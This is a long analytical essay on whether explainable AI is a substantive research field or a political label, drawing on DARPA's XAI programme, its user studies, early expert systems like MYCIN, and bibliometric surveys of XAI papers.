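# Is Explainable AI a Field of Research or a Political Label?

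## The question and the terms it depends on

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that aims to make the behaviour or outputs of AI models understandable to people. The name spread after 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a funding programme under it. The concern is older. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, already had a significant component for explaining its output. Researchers who use the name build methods that show which inputs mattered to a prediction, study how people use such information and, in some branches, trace the computations inside neural networks. Critics doubt that this work amounts to a science, and think the name reflects the demands of funders, regulators and marketing departments more than any shared question. Defenders reply that hospitals,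 banks and courts rely on models whose workings nobody there can follow, and that research on this problem has produced real results.

### What a refused applicant might want to know

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a model gave the application a low score, and the applicant asks why. She may want to know what to change before she applies again, or she may suspect that the decision rests on a false premise and want grounds to contest it. Lipton's 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay by a machine-learning researcher, opens with these two motives. She may also want to know whether her sex or her postcode counted against her. A developer at the bank who investigates the same refusal is probably looking for a bug, and a regulator cares more about the rule for all applicants than about this one applicant.

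Martens and colleagues make a distinction that applies across all of these, between questions about a model and questions about what it is used to assess. An applicant who asks "Why did the system deny me credit?" is asking about a piece of software, while "Why am I not credit-worthy?" is about her finances and how people in her position tend to repay. The bank could answer the first question in full, by telling her that her oldest account is eight months old and that the model gives this heavy weight, without answering the second. Similarly, if a model puts the probability of a tumour in a hospital scan at 90%, a radiologist can ask which patch of the image raised the number or what is happening in the tissue, and a correct answer about the image may contain nothing about the tissue.

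A trained model is a function from inputs to outputs. The bank's model takes a list of numbers (income, debts, age of accounts) and returns an estimated probability of repayment. To build it, engineers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a learning algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those outcomes. The engineers then test the function on cases they held back. The bank sets a threshold and refuses applicants who score below it. Nothing in this procedure makes the function depend on the reasons people repay. In an example from Lipton's revised essay, the only orange objects in a set of pictures are basketballs. A classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball, and it will still score well on held-back pictures from the same set.

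Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes three functions that are easily confused. The first, f, is the relation as it holds in the world, here between people's circumstances and repayment. The second, h, is the model's learned approximation of f. Someone may then fit a third, p, to h as a simpler function that a person can follow. Explaining the model means saying why h gives the outputs it does, whereas explaining the domain means saying why the things the model is about, such as borrowers, diseases or orbits, behave as they do, which concerns f.

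A person can understand a model perfectly and still draw a false conclusion from it about the world. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an outcome Y and two measurements, X₁ and X₂. X₂ is statistically independent of Y, and X₁ equals Y − X₂. The best linear model adds the two measurements, since (Y − X₂) + X₂ = Y. This model is easy to understand and predicts Y perfectly. It gives X₂ as much weight as X₁, although X₂ serves only to cancel the X₂ term in X₁. Statisticians call such a measurement a suppressor variable. In the medical version, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model has to correct for age and so gives it a weight. A doctor who understood the model perfectly would still be wrong to read that weight as a fact about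 the disease.

### Three kinds of black box

People call a model a black box when they cannot tell how it turns inputs into outputs. This can be because the model is secret, is too complex, or uses terms that mean nothing to them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" for the first two cases, where a function is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend.

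Secrecy does not depend on machine learning. A lender's scorecard might fit on an index card and still be a black box to an applicant if the lender won't show it to her. The remedy is disclosure, which a court, a legislature or a contract can require without any new research.

A neural network with a billion internal numbers is no easier to understand after the lender publishes them all. Somebody still has to do the technical work of replacing it with a simpler model, approximating it, or studying its insides.

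Opacity that comes from a model's terms is easier to miss, because the model can be both open and small. A score might depend on only three variables, each a blend of forty account statistics. The arithmetic would be easy, but nobody could say what it meant. Engineers could rebuild the model on quantities that people recognise, or someone could teach the reader what the existing quantities stand for. Which is better depends on the reader. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) treats opacity as relative to a person, since a developer, a medical specialist and a patient can each fail to understand the same model in a different way. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, also attributes part of the problem to the audience, listing three sources of opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine learning.

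These distinctions matter in practice. A law that forces companies to publish their models gives citizens little if the models are incomprehensible, and a research grant for explaining neural networks does not help an applicant who is denied information because it is a trade secret.

### Two routes to an explanation, and two meanings of the word

An interpretable model is one that its builders make readable from the start, such as a short list of rules. Rudin adds that no all-purpose definition exists, because what is readable or useful varies by domain. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. The most common type is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in an output. For a credit decision, it might give one number for the applicant's debts and another for their recently opened account. A persistent concern about post hoc explanations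 is faithfulness, or how closely they match what the model computes. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. Interpretable models avoid this problem because the rules people read are the rules the model uses. Rudin argues, partly for this reason, that high-stakes decisions should rest on such models.

Rudin also objects to the word "explanation". In XAI, she writes, it usually means a second model that replicates most of the behaviour of the first, so it concerns how the model works, not how the world works. She finds the word misleading even in that sense and would rather call many of these explanations summaries of predictions. Lipton uses a wider sense. He argues that an interpretation can be informative without showing how a model works internally, as when a diagnostic system shows a doctor similar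 past cases, and that sometimes the real aim is to explore the structure of the data.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, turn this contrast into a narrow and a broad view of the whole field. They describe work in particle physics that fits only the broad view. Physicists had a neural network that could tell signal from background. When researchers statistically removed certain physical information from the data, the network's performance collapsed. This showed what information the network had been using, but not how it extracted or stored it.

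Some people who use these tools take the broad view. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Understanding patterns in data was a goal for 58.8% of them, and debugging a model was a goal for 52.9%. The sample is small and made up of people with an interest in the subject, but the results suggest that people who use these tools, and not only philosophers, want to explain the domain.

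Some of the disagreement over XAI comes from switching between the two senses. Afroogh and colleagues observe that "explanation" in the field generally refers to how a model works. They also argue that XAI, if it is a science, should provide scientific explanations of real-world phenomena. A method built only to explain how a model works will nearly always fail that standard, but this is little evidence of how well it explains the model.

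### Lipton's complaint

The best-known statement of the sceptical case is the first version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Researchers often called their models interpretable, but few said what they meant. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined.

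He found at least five motives behind the demand. People wanted to trust a model, get hints about causes, know whether the model would still perform well in new conditions, extract more information for a human decision-maker, or check that the model's use was fair. Each motive arises when a good test score doesn't measure something people care about. The motives otherwise differ, and some are unclear. For example, if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then evidence of accuracy should be enough, and interpretability isn't needed.

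The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable are just as mixed. Lipton divides them into transparency and post hoc interpretability. A model can be transparent because a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because mathematicians can prove that the training procedure behaves well. These properties can conflict. Linear models have the best-understood training procedures, but they often need heavily engineered inputs to match a neural network, and then their parts lose their intuitive meaning. A deep enough decision tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Humans are also hard to classify, because they readily give reasons for their decisions but nobody can inspect the process that produced those decisions.

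The motives also conflict. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for using a simple type of model. Some factors in its scores are easy to manipulate. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending as before, which makes her no more likely to repay. An explanation that helps her raise her score can therefore make the score less accurate.

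In 2017 Lipton added that interpretability lacked a definition that a technical discipline could build on. Both remarks date from when the popular post hoc methods were new, so they can't be evidence of what researchers have done since. The complaint itself is older, though, and *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) traces the recognition that the problem was important and badly defined to the 1980s. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still see no consensus on what an explanation is. They found that only 11% of 617 conference papers from 2023 and 2024 formally defined the explanatory goal. They make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which have a target precise enough to test. Such an explanation identifies the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction, as in "with £4,000 less debt you would have got the loan".

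### What "political label" could mean

Someone who calls XAI a political label could be making any of three claims. The origin claim is that the name arose from outsiders' demands. The function claim is that the name's main effect is to reassure people. The emptiness claim is that the work done under the name has no shared question or test. Critics often assert all three at once, but each can be true while the others are false.

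The origin claim has obvious support. Afroogh and colleagues credit DARPA with turning an existing idea into a formal research enterprise, and the European Union's data-protection law, also adopted in 2016, with making XAI a matter of compliance. But a field named by a sponsor can still have substance. Wachter and colleagues developed the best-known version of counterfactual explanation in response to that law, and Moshkovitz and colleagues present this method as well defined.

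The function claim is about how explanations affect people, so testing it requires evidence from people. Lipton warned in 2016 that explanations designed to placate might end up plausible and misleading. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. But a sound method could also serve mainly to reassure people if a company used it only in its sales brochure. That would be a reason to criticize the company, but it would not invalidate the method's definition or tests.

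A research label can be empty without being political. Martens and colleagues suspect that researchers' interests drive much XAI work more than the needs of AI users do. Academics working with a vague term can produce hundreds of incompatible methods without any involvement from the military or regulators.

Whether XAI is a substantive field then depends on four criteria, which overlap with a checklist that Moshkovitz and colleagues propose for individual papers. One is that the field has a question that can be stated before anyone chooses a method. Haufe and colleagues argue that popular attribution methods lack such a question, because the "importance" they score is defined only as whatever the algorithm produces.

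It also needs tests that a method can fail. If the explanation for the refusal is that the account is new, an engineer can change the account's age and see whether the score changes. The test has to fit the question. In the example with X₁ and X₂, deleting X₂ ruins the predictions, so a deletion test would correctly show that X₂ is important to the model, but it would be wrong to conclude that X₂ is important in the domain.

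Results should accumulate, so that later work can build on earlier work or overturn it. Defenders of a looser approach point out that methods also came long before theory in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that they did but reject the comparison, because deep learning had benchmarks on which anyone could see the methods improving, and they see no comparable signal in XAI.

Finally, some uses of XAI should change decisions, as when the bank repairs its model or the radiologist overrules a model for a good reason. The practitioners' own reports are encouraging but weak evidence of this. About three quarters of the 34 respondents said XAI methods had helped them significantly or moderately, but 44.1% said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good.

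## The DARPA programme that named the field

DARPA formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015, began the research in May 2017 and ended the programme in 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal as helping end users to better understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems. The end users DARPA had in mind did military work. One was an intelligence analyst whose software flags items of interest in large amounts of video and text but raises many false alarms. Another was an operator who has to decide which missions to leave to a drone.

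Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, say that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent". The aim was to make systems understandable through effective explanations, and the researchers wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation. This choice means that tests have to check whether an explanation improves its reader's understanding, whereas a short list of rules can be transparent even if nobody reads it.

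In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for bidders, Gunning (2016) listed what a user should be able to ask a system: why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. These questions are all about the model, not its domain.

### How the programme worked

DARPA backed three technical strategies. Under "deep explanation", researchers modified neural networks so that the networks learned features people could recognise, or trained a second network to explain the first. Under "interpretable models", they looked for methods that learn more structured models. Under "model induction", they treated a finished model as a black box, fed it inputs, recorded the outputs and fitted a simpler model to the pattern. DARPA therefore used "explainable" to cover interpretable models as well as post hoc explanations. Gunning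 and Aha give the Bayesian rule list as one early example of an interpretable model. Rudin, who helped develop it, later criticised the practice of explaining black boxes.

Gunning had told bidders to expect between $800,000 and $2 million per team per year, and wanted each team to combine a machine-learning group with specialists in human–computer interaction. Eleven teams built systems, and their approaches had little in common. Rutgers University's team explained a classification by showing the user well-chosen examples from the training data. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could explain why it had classified something as a bicycle. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and worked out how to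 measure whether an explanation had succeeded. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator.

Gunning and Aha concede that an automatic score for explainability would be convenient, but they insist on experiments with people. The plan had four conditions. Some participants would do a task with an explainable system that explained every decision, some would get only partial explanations, and some would use the system with its explanations switched off. The rest would use a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. Switching the explanations on and off isolates their effect, because the model stays the same. Comparing the explainable system without its explanations to the state-of-the-art system shows whether making the model explainable worsened its performance, and the partial explanations show which components matter.

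The experimenters were to measure satisfaction, mental model, task performance and trust. For satisfaction, users rated the explanations. For the mental model, which is a person's working idea of how the system behaves, they predicted what it would do in new situations. Task performance was how well they did the job the system was supposed to help with. Trust counted in an explanation's favour only if it was appropriate, meaning that users knew when to rely on the system and when not to. An explanation that only soothed people would raise the ratings without improving the predictions, so this design could detect what the function claim alleges.

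The programme's plan for a shared test was less successful. In 2016 Gunning intended all the teams to work on common problems in the second phase. He warned bidders against problems tailored to a single project and raised the possibility of an open international competition. By 2019 Gunning and Aha described a second phase in which the developers and the evaluator selected the problems. Two of the teams tested their explanations on games they had built or customised. Results from different games can't show whose explanations were better, and Moshkovitz and colleagues still regret that XAI lacks the kind of common benchmark Gunning had planned.

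### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 slide deck by Matt Turek, who managed the programme in its later years. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiment in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, often on crowdworking sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that didn't. This is the least informative of the findings, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such subjective measures did not predict how well people performed on decision tasks.

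The findings on performance are more useful because they are specific about when explanations help. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the user to need help. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. They could also make performance worse, because interpreting them takes mental effort that the user then can't spend on the task. Letting users give the system advice, for instance by writing rules for a self-driving car, raised trust well beyond what explanations achieved alone. Turek presents these findings as a list of takeaways, without saying how large the effects were.

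Some individual results bear on what explanations are for. Rutgers and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnoses of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by showing radiologists similar scans with and without the condition. In a user study, the radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm than at predicting the condition. The system succeeded at explaining the model, and the result shows how much that can differ from explaining the domain. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong predictions. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of the time did alone, so here the explanation changed what someone could do about a faulty model.

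### Two teams that explained game-playing agents

The teams' own accounts are more candid than the summary slides. Oregon State University's team worked with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank and chose which of four quadrants to attack. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw the move and whatever explanation their group received. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

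One group got no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen the agent was focusing on. A third saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each action, and the last group saw both maps and bars. Only the group with both wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with nothing. The bars helped people predict the next move more than the maps did, but accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and no group showed evidence of improving with practice. The team concluded that no set-up was clearly best.

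The researchers suspected that people struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that lacks a coherent model of its world. They built a new agent that predicted the consequences of its actions several steps ahead, and displayed these predictions as a tree. In a comparison with 22 students, those who saw the tree made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while those who saw only a single step made 20. This was encouraging, but the team noticed that participants also spent effort working out how to use the explanations.

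So the team borrowed a procedure from the US Army, which devised the after-action review in the 1970s. Participants said what they expected to happen, watched, described what had happened and why, and suggested what the agent should have done differently. In a test of finding flaws in an agent's reasoning, people who followed the procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for those who did not. The people who followed it also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

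Because both groups in that test had the same explanations, the gain came from the procedure. Nobody used the procedure without explanations, so the test didn't measure how much the explanations contributed. Dodge and colleagues conclude that XAI is a kind of education, in which an explanation alone is no more effective than a textbook without a course.

A team led by the company Charles River Analytics ran into trouble earlier, with the agent itself. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent played well, and sometimes turned into a side street at the last moment before meeting an enemy. The researchers wanted explanations of the form "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy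 had not been there", but their method kept producing nonsense.

After a lot of debugging, Druce and colleagues began to suspect the agent. They removed enemies, moved the player to other parts of the board, and marked patches as already visited, and each change made the score collapse. The agent had in effect memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, and had learned no general rule about enemies that could be explained. They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what he would have done in a different scene. Other learning algorithms also proved fragile in environments that differed from their training, though more varied training helped. After training on 10,000 variants of another game, the type of algorithm behind the Amidar agent coped with 80% of unfamiliar variants, and another type coped with 90%.

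This is some of the best evidence from the programme that the work had substance. The fault did not show in the agent's score, as in Lipton's example of the orange basketballs. The researchers found it because they had a definite idea of what a correct explanation would imply, and the agent's behaviour contradicted that idea.

Their later experiments paired people with an AI helper in a customised version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers had planted faults in the helper that made it fail in about a third of the rounds. One version stopped fighting and walked toward the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants could choose when to use the helper, which gave them a reason to learn its weaknesses.

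Many participants formed wrong ideas about the AI and kept them. Some saw a few failures, called the AI terrible and were reluctant to use it again. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way. Others said the AI was "scared of the big enemies". To correct these ideas, the experimenters gave a tutorial, walked participants through contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour, and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. Participants then understood the AI better and performed better with it, and the team found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. Some participants used their own marines to lure enemies out of the quadrant where the AI would fail.

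The test was unusually clean because the researchers had planted the faults and so knew the correct explanation. The planted faults also made the test easier than most real cases, where the reason for a failure may not fit into one sentence. As at Oregon State, people benefited after someone had taught them to use the explanations, and an applicant reading a bank's refusal letter can't count on such teaching.

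### Explanation before DARPA

The questions in Gunning's briefing were about forty years old. In the 1970s MYCIN recommended treatments for infections by applying if-then rules. When it asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could ask why, and the program would show the rule it was trying to apply. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review by DARPA's psychology team, notes that a user could also ask MYCIN why it had not reached some other conclusion. That question is nearly the same as the "why not something else?" on DARPA's slides.

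The wish to reassure users is just as old. MYCIN's developers Scott, Clancey and colleagues open *Methods for Generating Explanations* by arguing that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) likewise observed that researchers increasingly valued explanation as a way to encourage acceptance. Mueller and colleagues cite a ranking of 15 abilities that doctors might want from a diagnostic program, in which explaining decisions came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. Yet MYCIN's main obstacles were practical. The wards had no terminals, staff had to enter patient data by hand, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

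Researchers also found the limits of these explanations early. One of MYCIN's rules held that an infection may be fungal if the patient lives in California's San Joaquin Valley. The program could display the rule but could not explain what living there has to do with fungi, because its builders had not included that knowledge. William Clancey, who joined the project in January 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) that by April he was writing an essay on why one simple rule about the antibiotic tetracycline was so hard to understand.

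In the 1980s, researchers working on expert systems like MYCIN concluded that repeating a program's steps is not enough to explain its conclusions. Moore and Swartout called the opposite belief the "recap-as-explanation myth". New systems represented the knowledge behind the rules, kept track of what a user already knew, and described the alternatives the program had rejected.

Machine learning researchers had their own version of the concern. Martens and colleagues trace it to Michalski's "comprehensibility postulate" of the 1980s, which held that people should be able to interpret the results of machine learning in natural language, and to research on black-box neural networks in the 1990s. In 1996, for example, Craven and Shavlik fitted decision trees to trained networks, a technique DARPA later called model induction.

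Most of this work then stopped. Mueller and colleagues describe an "Explainability Winter" of roughly two decades from the early 1990s, when declining interest in expert systems also reduced research on explaining them. They date the revival to the mid-2010s and attribute it to neural networks that neither users nor developers could understand. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that DARPA's strategies drew on work already under way, and that earlier researchers had put substantial effort into explanation but had fallen short of what users needed.

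### What DARPA added

DARPA gave scattered lines of work a common name, a budget and publicity, but the military agency's request did not create the field. Martens and colleagues note that people generally attribute the term to DARPA. A programme update, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), has a slide titled "XAI In the News" with 14 press headlines from that year. Five mention DARPA, and another reports that the software company Oracle was quietly researching "Explainable AI". The slide directly follows one on the need for explainable AI, but some of the interest it documents was in the programme itself.

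The new name may have made it easier to forget the old results. In 2019 Mueller and colleagues predicted that builders of the new systems would have to relearn many of the lessons of the 1980s, including the need to fit an explanation to its user's goals and knowledge. Two years later, the first lesson Druce and colleagues drew from the programme was that explanations need to be highly tailored. This knowledge was available inside the programme through Clancey, who lists his work for DARPA's psychology team in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, more than forty years after his essay on the tetracycline rule.

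A sponsor's label shows who paid for the work and which users the sponsor cared about, but whether the work has a question and a test depends on what researchers did with the money. DARPA made the research more rigorous in one important respect by requiring evidence that explanations helped people. Researchers outside the programme adopted the name much more readily than the requirement. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and found that such evaluations were still sparse and drew on hardly any cognitive or social science. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) cites a survey by Nauta and colleagues in which only 20% of evaluations of XAI methods involved users.

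## What surveys of the published papers show

There are now so many XAI papers that some researchers study them in bulk, counting which words the authors use, how they test their methods and who cites the results. One of these counts is the strongest empirical evidence for the function claim, which holds that XAI's main effect is to reassure people.

### The French regulator's study

Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, report on a study at the CNIL, France's data-protection authority. They wanted to know why a field that publishes thousands of papers a year still has no technique its members agree on. They collected more than 16,000 publications through Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and looked at vocabulary, types of article and the careers of the most-cited authors.

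From 2016, terms such as "explainable AI" suddenly became common and gradually displaced "interpretability". Berkouk and colleagues connect this with DARPA's programme. They also found that many of the reasons given for the work in the most-cited papers came from outside the laboratory. Users had to accept AI systems, companies had to comply with the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law), and the media and civil society were worried about fairness and accountability.

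The share of review articles, which summarise other people's papers, is at least five times as high in XAI as in comparable computer science topics. These reviews typically sort the methods into a taxonomy, but the criteria vary between reviews. The CNIL researchers conclude that the reviews have not given the field a lasting structure and mainly serve as guides for outsiders such as companies and regulators.

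Nearly 60 of the 100 most-cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, before they took up XAI. Only 10 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI generally appear in the XAI collection, and only one co-wrote any of the 100 most-cited XAI papers.

Berkouk and colleagues at the CNIL infer a division of labour in which researchers at the core of AI build models and improve their performance, while XAI researchers develop methods in response to outside objections that the models are opaque or unaccountable. Those methods help to reassure the public and justify using the models, so the core can carry on, protected from the most direct controversies. The researchers call XAI a "frontier space" and compare its role to a shield. They think the field doesn't settle because researchers are rewarded for meeting each new demand with a new method and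 gain little by consolidating the old ones. They contrast XAI with research on algorithmic fairness, where impossibility theorems changed which questions people asked. Proofs that popular explanation methods can fail have had much less effect on what XAI researchers do.

They stress that XAI researchers do not consciously intend any of this. The thesis is about the effects of a whole field's position, so a researcher's sincere interest in explanation is not evidence against it. This is reasonable, but it means the thesis can't be checked in the most obvious way, by asking researchers what they are trying to do.

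The thesis is also only a hypothesis, as the CNIL researchers say in *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* (2025), their introduction to the series. In an earlier conference abstract, *Heterogeneity without controversy*, Berkouk and colleagues (2024) wrote more bluntly that the field's primary objectives were to "fuel market strategies" and to satisfy institutions that demanded explanations. They also found it paradoxical that such an abundant literature had produced almost no controversy. This seems to overstate the lack of controversy. In 2019 one pair of researchers published "Attention is not Explanation", about a component of language models, and another pair replied with "Attention is not not Explanation". Moshkovitz and colleagues list this among the field's longstanding disputes.

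### What else could produce these figures

The change in vocabulary is good evidence for the origin claim but little evidence about function. Because the new words displaced older ones, some of the apparent growth must be relabelling. The history of nanotechnology also shows that a sponsor can popularise a name without depriving the research of substance. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) describes how, after the US government announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, other countries joined a funding race, institutes put "nanotechnology" in their names, and scientists who had been happy to call their work materials science used the new word in grant proposals. Publishers had launched 18 journals on the subject by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

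Some of the science was excellent and predated the nanotechnology boom. People now count the scanning tunnelling microscope, whose inventors won a Nobel Prize in 1986, as a landmark of nanotechnology, but their acceptance speech didn't mention the word. Rip and Voß argue that umbrella terms like "nanotechnology" first give scientists a protected space to pursue their own interests, and later give sponsors a way to press for useful results. On this account, much publicly funded science answers to outside demands, so the CNIL researchers need to show some other difference between XAI and nanotechnology.

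The large share of reviews could be such a difference, but it could also reflect a mixed readership. Medicine is the second most productive discipline in XAI after computer science, and a radiologist who wants to use an explanation method needs a guide to the options. The CNIL article doesn't name the comparable topics or give their ages. It would be fairer to compare XAI with other fields that had many outside users at the same age, and to check whether their share of reviews fell as they matured.

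An even simpler explanation for the 60% figure is that deep learning took off around 2012, so an established researcher who turned to XAI in 2016 had had only about four years to publish on deep learning. Many may have come from older branches of AI where researchers already cared about readable models. *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* attributes about a third of XAI contributions to the fuzzy logic community, which works with statements that can be partly true, such as "the debt is high". Such researchers would be new to deep learning but already familiar with the problem of explanation.

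Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether ten out of a hundred leading AI authors is low, because most leading researchers probably stay out of any given subfield. The equivalent figures for privacy, fairness or robustness would make this one much more informative.

Other citation data suggest an ordinary exchange of ideas between disciplines. For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), Jacovi collected 5,199 papers and found that a growing share had authors from two or more fields. XAI papers in computer science cite those in psychology more often than psychology papers cite them, whereas XAI papers in medicine mostly cite computer science. This would fit a field in which computer scientists take ideas about explanation from psychologists and supply methods to doctors. Jacovi warns that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use the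 field's usual keywords. The pattern is also compatible with the shield thesis, since a field can be interdisciplinary and still mainly reassure people.

### Tests that could separate the readings

If XAI only shields the core of AI from outsiders, the people who build models should have little use for its results. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) looked for such use in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They built a network of 185,384 publications, made up of all the papers from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, everything those papers cited, and everything that cited them. They then examined the role of "interpretability and analysis" papers in this network.

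Most citations to interpretability papers came from researchers working on other topics. Interpretability papers also lay on the shortest citation path between two other papers more often than papers on any topic except large language models. In a survey of 138 people, most of whom did not work on interpretability, only 6.5% said it had no effect on their work. Of those who worked on other topics, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed their view of what models can and cannot do.

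But most respondents in the same study thought that progress would have been slower but not impossible without interpretability research, and those who knew the research best rated its contribution lower. For engineering large language models, 31% thought it unimportant, the highest figure for any of the five subfields in the survey. Mosbach and colleagues also looked closely at highly influential papers from outside the subfield and found that these papers cited interpretability findings but were not driven by them.

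Their category is also wider than XAI, because it includes almost any study of how language models behave. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that this research is aimed only at people who don't build models. They fit a weaker version of the CNIL's thesis, in which model builders read the research and find it interesting but could build their models without it.

Citation data can't measure whether explanations reassure people. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer, in which people trusted genuine explanations about as much as placebo explanations that contained no useful information. This shows that an explanation can reassure someone regardless of its content, but not that reassurance is the field's main effect. To show that, someone would have to study how hospitals and banks use explanation methods, and compare how often the methods helped to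 get a system approved with how often they led anyone to change or reject it.

### What 617 conference papers contain

Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at what the papers do instead of who wrote them. They took 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The questions were about what a paper claimed to do, not whether it succeeded. The results were:

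| Claim in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Shows a concrete practical effect, such as debugging a model | 76% |
| Tests the faithfulness of its explanations | 56% |
| Proposes a new way to measure explanations | 17% |
| Formally defines its explanatory goal | 11% |
| Includes a study with users | 11% |

To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 of the questions by hand and agreed with it 88% of the time. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% doesn't undermine the finding that most papers propose methods, but it is as large as the two 11% figures. The share of papers with user studies was between 9% and 11% at every conference, so random error is an unlikely explanation, though a consistent mistake by the language model would produce the same pattern.

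A second count gives a much lower figure for user studies. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 XAI papers in a large database. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", which left 253 papers. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included tests of their methods on people.

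This figure is best read as a minimum, because the search did not include the phrase "user study", probably the most common name for such a test, and would miss any experiment not mentioned in the abstract. Suh and colleagues note that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the true figure would be only 7%. Some of the tests they found were also poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many relied on questions such as whether participants thought the method was explainable.

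The two counts give different numbers, but both show that tests on people are rare. This gives the function claim limited support. If hardly anyone checks whether an explanation helps its reader, useless but comforting explanations can stay in use, though the counts don't show how many do.

The high share of new methods supports the complaint that researchers produce methods before they have settled on a question. Regulators may not be the cause, since machine-learning conferences reward new methods in general. Without the equivalent figure for other topics at the same conferences, we can't tell whether 77% is unusual. About a quarter of the 617 papers claimed to be mainly about post hoc explanation, which Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize, while half claimed to be mainly about interpretable models. The low figures for definitions and user studies therefore describe the literature as a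 whole, including work on the interpretable models that critics of post hoc methods recommend.

### What 34 users reported

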